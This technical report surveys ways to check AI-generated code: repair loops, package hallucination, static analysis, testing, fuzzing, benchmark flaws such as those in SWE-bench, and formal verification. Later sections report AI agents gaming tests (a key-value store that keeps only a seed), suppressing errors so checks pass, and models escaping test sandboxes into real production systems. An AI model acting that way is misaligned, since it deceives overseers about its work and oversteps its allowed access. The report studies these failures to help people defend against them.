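For renaming a function across several files, grep succeeded every time. The server succeeded in 67% of cases, or 83% if it also returned the text around each reference. In the rename that still failed, the agent had missed a comment containing the old name, which would not have stopped the program from running. More seriously, a server may return incomplete results until it has indexed the project. In one case it found one reference at first and 14 after opening all the files.

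*LACUNA* (2026) fills typed holes in a Scala program while it runs. When the program reaches a hole, a model writes the missing code, and the compiler checks that code against the expected type.

### After generation: the repair loop

One of GPT-4's first attempts at the painting app contained the call `updateGrid(model, -1, -1, emoji)`. The repair loop then ran as follows:

1. **Message.** The language server reported that `model` had the wrong type, since `updateGrid` needs a `Grid`. It also reported an undefined variable, `grid`, in another branch.
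2. **Edit.** GPT-4 received both messages and rewrote the function. It now extracted `grid` from `model` and called `updateGrid(grid, -1, -1, emoji)`.
3. **Recheck.** The server checked the whole program again, because a repair can introduce new errors.
4. **Stopping rule.** The loop ends when no errors remain, or after two rounds.

The repaired code type-checks, but it still tries to stamp an emoji at row −1, column −1 when the user has only selected an emoji. Whether this causes a problem depends on how `updateGrid` handles a position outside the grid, which its type does not specify.

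Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, measured how much each further round of feedback helps. They ran several existing tools for up to ten rounds with three inexpensive models, using compiler errors or test failures as feedback. The table shows the average percentage increase in completed tasks over the previous round.

| Task | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
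| Writing tests, with a basic prompt | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Writing code, with the tool INTERVENOR | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Translating code, with the tool LDB | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A limit of about four rounds therefore seems sensible for such models. If the same error keeps coming back, it also makes sense to stop early and start again or ask a person.

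Error messages help most when they locate the fault. Zhang and Kothari found in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) that models repaired syntax and run-time errors far more easily than faulty logic. A repair loop also cannot make up for missing context. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026), a model with up to four rounds of repair but without relevant context scored 11.75 percentage points below one with both. Good context can also reduce repair work. In the Hazel experiment, runs with error rounds used an average of 5,757 tokens when GPT-4 had only the type definitions, and 3,593 when it also had the function headers.

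### Checking afterwards or restricting tokens

If a system accepts only programs that compile, both approaches give the same assurance about its output, but they have different requirements and fail in different ways.

| | Restricting tokens | Checking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Token probabilities at each step | Text only |
| Languages | Those with a checker for unfinished programs, which may support only part of the language | Any with a compiler or analyser |
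| Cost | Slower generation, by 39–52% in the TypeScript study described earlier | One check if the first draft passes, and a further model call for each repair |
| Typical failure | The model takes a poor detour around a blocked token | The model runs out of rounds |

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested software that runs a security analyser after each line that leaves the code syntactically valid. If the analyser raises an alert, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue. This and a similar method used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many output tokens as generation without guidance, while methods that repeatedly revised whole programs used up to 24.1 times as many. But with a fast model, the frequent interruptions made generation 3.4 to 9.6 times slower.

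### Whether the programming language matters

A statically typed language gives a repair loop more errors to work with, because its compiler checks types before the program runs. For this reason, *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) argues that models should write in typed languages, especially Rust. Rust's ownership rules give every value a single owner and prevent code from using memory after the program has freed it. This guarantee holds whether a person or a model wrote the code, except in parts explicitly marked as unsafe.

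It is less clear that typed languages make agents' programs more reliable overall. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company that switched from Claude Opus to a cheaper local model. The share of code changes that were fixes rose from 48.4% to 86.8% in Python, but only from 41.7% to 63.3% in TypeScript. TypeScript's compiler may have caught some of the weaker model's mistakes before they needed separate fixes. But the data come from one codebase, and the work may have differed before and after the switch.

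*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Five models, running as agents, attempted the same 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and could run all the tests. Accuracy was similar across languages, except that one model did much worse in OCaml. OCaml took 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens as Python, despite its strict type system. The agents kept producing OCaml programs that did not compile, and some wrote a Python version first.

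Models' familiarity with each language probably explains much of this. A large public collection of training code has about 200 GB each of Python and Java, 12 GB of Rust and even less OCaml. But familiarity can't explain everything, since some models used more tokens in Java than in Python despite the similar amounts of training code. Types can also add little on short contest problems with full tests. On long tasks in large projects, *LoLBench* (2026) found that agents did better in Python, C, C++ and Rust than in Java, Go and TypeScript, which fits neither explanation neatly.

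A project can also use types to enforce a particular safety rule. For example, it can give validated input its own type, so that the compiler rejects unchecked text in a database query. In *TypePilot*, Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2025) had models use Scala's type system in a similar way. This substantially reduced input-validation and injection flaws, whereas asking for more secure code often failed. The evidence therefore favors using types to exclude specific errors, but gives little reason to move a project to a language the model knows less well.

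### Invented package names

Models sometimes import packages that do not exist. Python looks for an imported package only when the program runs, so a syntax check does not detect the missing package. An attacker can register the invented name on a public registry and upload malicious code under it. The package then installs normally, so the import no longer causes an error. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack slopsquatting.

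In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 answers to Python and JavaScript questions from five models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist at the time, and 2.2% to 3.4% of the answers contained at least one such name. In 2024, an average of 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The 2026 models answered without searching the web or a registry, so an agent that looks packages up may do better.

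All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker could reach users of several models by registering just one of them. Over about six months, someone registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

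Checking that a package exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names that small local models made up already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI, the Python registry. A repair loop can increase the risk if the agent responds to a "module not found" error by installing whatever package has that name. It is safer to let agents install only packages from an approved list and to have a person review additions to the list.

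### Security flaws in code that works

Insecure code often compiles and does what the user asked. For example, a program that unpacks archives may handle ordinary ones correctly but let a specially made archive write files outside the destination folder.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. The instructions described only the required functions and did not mention security. The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. The best result came from Claude Fable 5. Every task came from a place where a real project had a flaw, and the benchmark favors difficult cases, so these figures do not show that three quarters of all agent-written code is vulnerable.

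Existing code also influences the code a model generates. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave agents identical tasks in projects with secure or insecure neighboring code and found that agents copied the insecure patterns. The agents often recognized the flaws when asked to review their own work, so a separate review step is worthwhile.

Security analysers search for known dangerous patterns, such as running text as code. Some, including CodeQL, also trace untrusted input through the program to sensitive operations. Security analysers are much less likely to detect missing code. For example, a function that shows any customer's record to any logged-in user lacks a permission check, but each of its lines may look harmless.

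*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compares two static analysers with human labels on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, an older model. The human reviewers checked each program for one particular weakness and found it in 39% of them.

| Analyser | Share of vulnerable programs flagged | Share of flagged programs that were vulnerable |
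|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both agreeing | 30% | 76% |

The alerts were more accurate than flagging programs at random, which would have been right 39% of the time. But CodeQL missed two thirds of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep nearly half. The results depend heavily on the kind of flaw. Lunghi and colleagues tested Semgrep and Bandit, a Python analyser, on a benchmark whose weaknesses often have no recognizable pattern. Together, the two tools flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

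### False alarms and silenced errors

A false alarm can lead a model to break correct code. In one set of tasks from Lunghi and colleagues, a web server had to accept connections from outside its container, but Semgrep flagged the setting that allowed this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task's requirements first. With Semgrep's guidance, the share of working applications from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. Developers should therefore switch off rules that conflict with the task before the loop starts.

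The opposite problem is an edit that removes an alert but leaves the program insecure. On tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag their solutions, giving Qwen2.5-72B alerts during generation raised the share of its programs that worked and had no alerts from 19.2% to 44.3%. But according to a judging model, the share that worked and were secure did not rise (34.7% before, 30.6% after). The judging model agreed with two human experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. For DeepSeek, the share of working, secure programs rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. Repeated self-criticism without an analyser reached 63.5%, but used more than ten times as many tokens.

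Compiler errors can disappear in the same way. Suppose a TypeScript program should reject orders with a negative total:

```
if (order.total < 0) reject(order);
```

The compiler reports that `order.total` may be undefined. At least three edits remove the error without dealing with a missing total:

| Edit | What happens when the program runs |
|---|---|
| A cast, `(order.total as number) < 0` | The program accepts an order with no total, because comparing `undefined` with 0 gives false |
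| Deleting the line | The program also accepts negative totals |
| Adding the comment `@ts-expect-error` above the line | The result is the same as with the cast, and the comment also hides any later type error on that line |

A real repair depends on what should happen to an order without a total, which the error message does not specify. A test with a negative total would expose the deleted line but neither of the other two edits.

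Suppressing an error is sometimes reasonable if a person reviews the suppression. The agents in *AgenticTyper* (2026) add types to old JavaScript projects without changing what the programs do. When an agent can't resolve an error without changing the program's behavior, it adds a suppression comment, and marks it for human review if the error looks like a real bug. After every edit, the system compares the compiled JavaScript with the original and alerts the agent to any difference. In ordinary development, where behavior is supposed to change, a simpler safeguard is to search each edit for new casts, new suppression comments and deleted checks, and have a person approve them.

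## Testing generated code, and what passing tests shows

A test runs the code, unlike a compiler or a static analyser. It needs a way to determine whether the result is right, called a test oracle. The oracle may be a list of expected answers, a slower program known to be correct, or a check of a contract's postcondition. Tests can find faults that no type rule covers, but only on the inputs tested.

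### What a run of passed tests establishes

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently at random. The probability that every test passes is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A program that fails on 0.3% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. If a program passes all 1,000, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n passes is 3/n, so it takes about three million tests to lower the limit to one in a million. A failure rate of 0.3% would still cause 3,000 failures a day in a service that runs the code a million times a day.

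The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose a sorting program wrongly drops repeated numbers. If each test list has ten numbers drawn from all the 32-bit integers, only about one list in 95 million contains a repeat, so a thousand tests will almost certainly miss the bug. If the numbers come from 0 to 9 instead, 99.96% of the lists contain a repeat, and the first test will probably expose the bug. Lists of customers' ages also tend to contain repeats, so the program could pass the first kind of test and still often fail on them.

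Random tests are also poor at finding a bug that only one value triggers. In Java, the standard absolute-value function returns a negative number for exactly one 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, because the correct answer is one too large to fit in 32 bits. There are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) such integers, so a million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of including this one. Testing every value is feasible, since it would take 72 minutes at a million tests per second. But for a function with two such inputs, testing every pair would take about 585,000 years. A tester who tries the smallest and largest integers finds the bug immediately.

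### Property-based testing

Writing an expected answer for each of a thousand inputs is impractical. In property-based testing, the programmer instead writes a general property the program should have, and a tool generates the inputs. *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles, 2026) gives as examples that no input should crash the program, that addition should give the same result in either order, and that a physics simulation should always conserve momentum.

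For sorting, the contract itself can serve as the property. With Hypothesis, a Python tool, the test looks like this:

```
@given(lists(integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    zs = sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(zs, zs[1:]))
    assert Counter(zs) == Counter(xs)
```

The first line makes Hypothesis generate lists of integers. The two assertions check that the output is in order and that it contains every number as often as the input does. When an assertion fails, the tool tries simpler versions of the input and reports the simplest one that still fails. For the program that drops repeated numbers, this would be a list such as `[0, 0]`, which makes the cause easy to see.

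Most programs have no full contract, but they often have weaker properties that are easy to write. Compressing a file and then decompressing it should give back the original. Sorting a list twice should give the same result as sorting it once. But weaker properties let more wrong programs pass. For example, a program that always returns the empty list passes the sorting test.

Language models can suggest properties too. Anthropic describes an agent that reads a function's name, type annotations, documentation and comments, infers what should always be true of the function, and writes Hypothesis tests to check it. A failed test may mean that the code is wrong or that the agent misread the documentation, so someone has to look at the failure before changing the code.

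### Coverage-guided fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, usually to make it crash. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches. It keeps any input that reaches new code and makes small random changes to it to produce the next ones. The following program shows why this helps:

```
if data[0] == "B":
    if data[1] == "U":
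        if data[2] == "G":
            if data[3] == "!":
                crash()
```

Each character takes one byte, with 256 possible values, so a random four-byte input has a 1 in 2³² chance of causing the crash. If the fuzzer instead changes one randomly chosen byte at a time to a random value, it needs an average of 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts to get the "B" right. This input reaches the second line, so the fuzzer keeps it and works on the next byte. The whole search takes about 4,096 attempts instead of 4.3 billion.

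If the program compared all four bytes in one step, a partly correct input would reach no new code, and a fuzzer that relied only on coverage would have to guess all four bytes at once, at random. Coverage doesn't help with the absolute-value bug either. The integer that triggers it follows the same path through the code as every other negative number, so a test suite can execute every line and still miss the bug.

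A fuzzer that looks only for crashes also misses wrong answers. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) describes a bug in Rust's library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The pattern `.abb|b` matches either any character followed by "abb", or a "b" alone. In the text "zabb", the first match should be the whole text, but an older version of the library returned only the final "b". Another programmer's fuzzer missed this bug because it had no oracle to provide the right answer. matklad's own small fuzzer found a different bug in that version, and then this one.

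As matklad acknowledges, this is weak evidence of how well fuzzing finds unknown bugs, since the author knew which bug to look for. The second bug makes the case somewhat stronger. matklad also recommends that whenever a bug escapes the fuzzer, developers first improve the fuzzer until it finds that bug and related ones, and only then fix the code.

### Logic bugs without a general oracle

A crash is a fault in almost any program, but many other faults depend on what the program is for. If an online shop lets a customer claim the same refund twice, the code may still run without an error, so a fuzzer has nothing to detect.

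Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) defines a logic bug as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules of how the software should work. Fleischer, Matrosov, Carlini and Nasr compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, both known ones and previously undiscovered vulnerabilities. The simplest methods worked best, so a team looking for logic bugs should try a simple method before building an elaborate system.

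Finding more bugs also creates more work for software maintainers. Keles filed more than 500 bug reports in about a month, after personally sorting as many as possible, and still wondered whether bugs that billions of people had never run into mattered. A bug report is more useful if it includes a failing input and the rule the program broke.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how good a test suite is by making small changes to the program and counting how many of the changed programs, called mutants, fail a test. The table shows three mutants of the insertion-based sorting program from the beginning of the report. The original program uses the comparison `x <= ys[0]`, and the test suite has one test, which requires `[3, 1, 2]` to give `[1, 2, 3]`.

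| Comparison in the mutant | Output for `[3, 1, 2]` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `x >= ys[0]` | `[3, 2, 1]` | The test fails, so it detects the mutant |
| `x <= 1` | `[1, 2, 3]` | The test passes, although this program turns `[2, 3]` into `[3, 2]` |
| `x < ys[0]` | `[1, 2, 3]` | The test passes, and so would any other correct test on integers |

The single test executes every line of the program, so line coverage is 100%. The second mutant shows that the test is still too weak and helps identify another to add, such as one on `[2, 3]`.

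The third mutant behaves exactly like the original on integers, because it only changes which of two equal numbers comes first. Such equivalent mutants make the results harder to interpret, since no algorithm can always tell them apart from mutants that a better test would catch. The other drawback is running time, since the tool may have to run the whole test suite once for each mutant. Mutants can also reveal gaps in a formal specification.

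### From HumanEval to SWE-bench

Benchmarks for code generation mostly count a program as correct if it passes their tests, so weak tests inflate the scores. HumanEval, OpenAI's set of small programming problems, has fewer than eight tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) presented EvalPlus, which adds test inputs written by a language model and others made by changing existing inputs. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has 80 times as many tests, according to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025). *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that the new tests lowered pass@k by 13.6% to 15.3% on average.

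Most of the added tests were redundant. A version of HumanEval+ with 47 times fewer tests was about as effective, so the choice of inputs mattered more than their number.

SWE-bench, also from 2023, replaced small exercises with real maintenance work. Each task comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen:

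- Tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved.
- Tests that passed before and should still pass, which check that the patch has not broken anything else.

Some SWE-bench tests rejected correct patches, and some issues were described too vaguely to solve. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these 500 tasks as a more reliable measure, and developers of leading models soon routinely reported their scores on them.

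### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Later studies applied stricter checks to patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang, Pradel and Liu in which 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed tests written by the projects' own developers.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) used coverage and mutation to write new tests. It first added tests for code that a patch affects but no existing test runs. A language model then wrote plausible but incorrect patches that passed the existing tests, and wrote new tests to reject them. When the researchers applied the new tests to the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all 30 changed rank.

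*SWE-Proof* (2026) used an adversarial auditor, which tried to write a test that an agent's patch fails and the original human-written patch passes.

| Check on patches that had already passed | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Developers' own tests, cited by Krentsel and colleagues | 7.8% |
| Tests added by *SWE-ABS* | 19.8% (2,184 of 11,041) |
| Tests from the auditor in *SWE-Proof* | 26.8% |

These figures come from different sets of patches, so they differ not only because some checks were stricter than others. Some of the rejected patches may also be correct, because a test based on the human-written patch can enforce a detail that the issue never mentions, such as the wording of an error message. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS researchers found that some of their new tests were tied to the human patch in 53 of the 500 tasks, and they corrected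 or removed those tests before counting the rejected patches. Between a tenth and a quarter of the passing patches were probably wrong, depending on the agent and on what counts as wrong.

A patch can also be correct but not good enough for a project to accept. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a manual review of 15 sets of changes written by an agent. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each acceptable. For those that passed all the human-written tests, the average was still 26 minutes, and none would have taken less than 15. The sample is small and agents have improved since, but tests of behavior do not measure qualities such as readability and documentation.

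### Tests that reject correct patches

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen to 80.9%, and progress had slowed. To find out why, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults:

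| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue does not mention, so many valid patches fail |
| The tests check behavior that the task does not describe | 18.8% | The original patch fixed three issues, but the task describes only one of them |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

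The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, even if the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit have no faults. A model that relied only on the task descriptions would therefore have struggled to score much above 84%.

The issues and their solutions are public, and some models had been trained on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. When prompted, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of certain tasks or their solutions, sometimes word for word. The narrow tests make this problem worse because they favor models that can reproduce the required names from a memorized solution over models that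 solve the problem afresh.

### Which benchmarks are still informative

At the end of 2026, HumanEval is mainly of historical interest. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. When two leading models differ by a few points on this benchmark, the gap probably reflects faulty tests and memorized solutions as much as skill.

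In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had found less memorized material there, and no model could reproduce a complete solution. But *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that people have also publicly identified faults in 119 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks. A corrected version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, revises 102 of these, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. The corrected version is the better choice for comparing models on public tasks.

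Auditing benchmarks with language models is cheaper than assembling panels of engineers, but the results are easy to overrate because a model may flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* cites a finding that counting every such flag as a success can overstate the share of known faults detected by up to 54 percentage points.

Unpublished tasks avoid the problem of memorized solutions. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts in each field write such tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, which is slow and expensive. A company choosing a coding agent can do something similar on a small scale by trying each candidate on a few dozen recent issues from its private code and having its usual reviewers judge the patches.

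### Why optimizing against tests favors programs that game them

Krentsel and colleagues describe a coding agent assigned to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test. But it would have lost any real user's data, because it no longer stored the values it was given. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program kept only a seed, a starting number from which it could recalculate each value when needed.

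Several of the same researchers had first reported the case in May 2026, in *The Time Is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*. It became more widely known in November, when *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) described a conference talk about it by Ion Stoica, one of the researchers.

Krentsel and colleagues attribute the failure to two gaps. The written requirements did not include the rule that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, which seemed too obvious to mention. The test data could also be predicted from a seed, unlike real data. The researchers recommend adding the missing requirement and testing with unpredictable values. They also suggest a monitor that compares the values the store returns in use with those that users saved.

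As in evolutionary search, generating many programs and keeping those that pass makes this kind of result more likely. The 3/n rule assumes that nobody selected the program for passing the tests. A program that fails on 0.3% of inputs has a 5% chance of passing a thousand random tests. If an agent writes 20 different programs with this failure rate and runs a thousand new tests on each, the chance that at least one of them passes is 64%. If it uses the same tests every time and can see which ones fail, it can also adjust the program to those particular inputs. In the extreme case, the program simply contains the expected answers:

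```
if xs == [3, 1, 2]: return [1, 2, 3]
```

Reinforcement learning can make a model use such tricks more often, because it rewards them as much as correct solutions. For example, if a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard tasks, and five solve the task properly while 20 pass the tests by a trick, four fifths of the rewarded programs are wrong. This share tends to rise as the tasks get harder relative to the model's ability.

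Neither process requires an intention to deceive. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a load balancer, which is supposed to spread work evenly among parts of a system. An optimizer improved its score by sending no work to some parts. Human engineers would probably have rejected both this and the database that stores nothing, because they know what such systems are for.

Agents have also gone outside the task to get a better result. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a security evaluation and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the benchmark's solutions. A review of 141,006 evaluation runs of Claude models found three in which a model reached real organizations' systems through a misconfigured test environment, although the model had been told it had no internet access. The models treated the real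 systems as part of the exercise, and Anthropic blamed the failure mainly on the test setup. This rate is very low, but it does not show how often a model would use such an opening if every environment had one.

The most useful precaution is to hide some tests from the agent and run them only at the end. These should use different inputs from the visible tests, and ideally come from a different source. If the agent sees the results and tries again, it gradually begins optimizing for the hidden tests too, so the team needs to replace them from time to time. The team should also prevent the agent from editing the tests used to judge its work.

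### Tests written by the same model as the code

An agent that writes a feature often writes its tests too. These tests catch slips, such as a wrong index or an unhandled empty list, but they are much less likely to catch a misunderstanding. If the agent misreads an ambiguous request, such as the earlier one to remove duplicates, it will probably base both the program and the expected answers on that misreading, and every test will pass.

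Tests that share a program's misunderstandings can let through many more wrong programs. In an invented example, 10% of an agent's programs are wrong. If its tests catch 80% of them, whatever the cause of the error, 2% of all programs are wrong but pass. If half of the wrong programs instead come from misunderstandings that the tests share, the tests catch none of those and 80% of the rest. Then 6% of all programs are wrong but pass, 5% because of a shared misunderstanding and 1% because the tests missed an ordinary mistake.

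An agent that writes tests after reading the finished code can also go wrong by recording whatever the code does as the expected result. Such tests are useful for detecting later changes in behavior, but they treat existing bugs as correct. *Floe Hits Alpha*, an account of building a data platform entirely with AI-written code, describes tests that passed because the same agent had written both the tests and the implementation and was trying to get the work finished.

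Using a different model to write the tests helps if the two models make different mistakes, but not if the description given to both omits a requirement. Krentsel and colleagues make the same point about automated reviewers, which can examine a program more thoroughly but provide no new evidence about what the user wanted.

Heavy automated testing can still work well. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* recommends fuzzing as the default way to test agent-written code. It reports that a workflow with heavy testing and no code review gave much better results than any workflow that relied on review. A skeptic who tried fuzzing with Claude quickly found several classes of bugs worth fixing. This is one practitioner's experience, at a company with an unusually strong testing tradition, but it makes sense that fuzzing helps, because its random inputs can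 reach cases that the model neither handled in the code nor covered in its tests.

The oracle needs similar independence. Before the agent starts, a user can supply a few worked examples with inputs for which the likely readings of the request give different answers. For the request to remove duplicates, the input `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` is enough.

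## Generating code together with a machine-checked proof

A proof can cover the inputs that tests leave out because checking it doesn't require running the program. It reduces the question of whether the program meets its contract to a finite list of logical statements, called proof obligations, that software can check. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" to mean generating both code and such a proof from a formal specification.

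### How to prove a loop correct

The following program finds the largest element of an array. Its language, Dafny, has a built-in verifier.

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
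    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
    decreases a.Length - i
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the array is not empty. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition that no element is larger than `m` and that `m` is one of the elements. The `invariant` and `decreases` lines only help the verifier, and Dafny leaves them out of the compiled program.

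A loop invariant is a condition that holds every time the program reaches the loop's test. Here the condition is that m is the largest of the first i elements. The verifier has to establish three obligations:

1. The invariant holds at the start. At that point i is 1 and m is `a[0]`, the only element examined so far. The precondition guarantees that this element exists.
2. Each step preserves the invariant. Suppose m is the largest of the first i elements. If `a[i]` is larger, the program sets m to `a[i]`, which is then larger than all the earlier elements too. Otherwise m stays the same and is at least as large as `a[i]`. In both cases m is now the largest of the first i + 1 elements, and the program adds 1 to i.
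3. The invariant implies the postcondition at the end. The loop stops when i is no longer less than `a.Length`. The invariant also limits i to at most `a.Length`, so the two are equal, and m is the largest element of the whole array.

This is a proof by induction, so it covers arrays of every length. The verifier separately proves that the loop ends, using the quantity in the `decreases` line, `a.Length - i`, which gets smaller at every step and never falls below zero. It also checks that `a[i]` never reads outside the array.

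An invariant can be true in every real run and still fail the second obligation. Suppose a loop starts with i = 0 and adds 2 as long as i < 10. The condition i ≤ 10 always holds, but when the verifier checks an iteration, it assumes only the invariant and the loop condition. It must therefore allow for i = 9, which the next step would increase to 11. Adding the condition that i is even to the invariant fixes the proof by ruling out i = 9.

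Finding invariants that are strong enough is often the hardest part of a proof. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, therefore test candidate invariants before trying to prove them. Their tool runs a Python version of the program on random inputs and checks that each condition holds. It then changes the recorded values in ways that keep the invariant true, and checks whether one more step breaks it. In the example above, this could find i = 9. The researchers also ran the tool on seven obligations that they had been unable to prove with any other technique, and all seven were false.

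### SMT-based verifiers and proof assistants

Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, turn each obligation into a formula for an SMT solver. For the second obligation, the solver searches for values that satisfy the invariant before a step and violate it afterwards. If it shows that none exist, it has proved the obligation. The programmer supplies the invariants and, for harder facts, lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove larger ones).

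In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly called Coq), the author has to supply the proof itself, usually as a series of commands called tactics. After each tactic, the system shows what remains to be proved. Suppose a recursive function `largest` returns 0 for an empty list of natural numbers, and otherwise the larger of the first number and the largest of the rest. Partway through a proof by induction, Lean would display something like this:

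```
x : Nat
rest : List Nat
ih : ∀ y ∈ rest, y ≤ largest rest
⊢ ∀ y ∈ x :: rest, y ≤ max x (largest rest)
```

The line `ih` is the induction hypothesis, which the proof may use. The last line is the goal, namely that no number in the longer list exceeds the new maximum.

| | Dafny and Verus | Lean and Rocq |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | The solver proves most small steps | The author guides the proof, with automatic tactics for some steps |
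| Information after a failure | The obligation that failed, or only a timeout | The exact goal that remains |
| Stability | A small change can turn a quick proof into a timeout | A change can break a proof script, but at an identifiable step |
| Expressiveness | Best for properties that fit the solver's logic | Nearly all of mathematics |
| What must be right | The verifier and a large SMT solver | Mainly a small kernel |

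SMT solvers are very dependable on simple queries. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 account of using an AI agent with Lean, mentions that SMT solvers run a billion times a day in Amazon's access controls for stored data. The solvers are less predictable when formulas contain many "for all" conditions, because the solver has to guess which values to try for each.

Wesselink and colleagues met this problem when verifying the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which finds the points in a graph that every route to a given destination must pass through. After they hid some of the definitions from the solver, it still timed out 36 times on the main method. Hiding all the definitions in that method and proving each necessary fact in a separate lemma removed every timeout and cut the solver's work by 93%. Checking assertions one at a time reduced the work by 95% for another algorithm, but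 made the solver run out of memory on a third. These changes do not affect what is proved, so the time it takes to finish a proof can have little to do with how hard the mathematics is.

The automation also requires more trust. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) points out that SMT solvers are large programs with a history of bugs, whereas Lean relies on a small kernel.

### The generate-verify-repair loop

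The harness, the software that runs the model and checks its answers, starts with a file that contains the specification and gaps for the code and proof. In Bursuc and colleagues' experiments, the loop works as follows:

1. The harness sends the file to the model.
2. The model writes the code together with its invariants and lemmas or, in Lean, its tactics.
3. The harness searches the answer for forbidden shortcuts and inserts it into the original file.
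4. The verifier checks the completed file.
5. If steps 3 and 4 find no problem, the harness accepts the program. Otherwise it sends the error messages to the model, which tries again until it reaches a fixed limit, usually five attempts.

If the model left out the last invariant in `Max`, for example, Dafny would report that it could not prove the second postcondition, and the model could add the missing line. The cause of an error is often less clear, because a failed obligation may mean that the code is wrong, the invariant is too weak, or the solver missed a valid proof. The model may therefore change the code as well as the proof.

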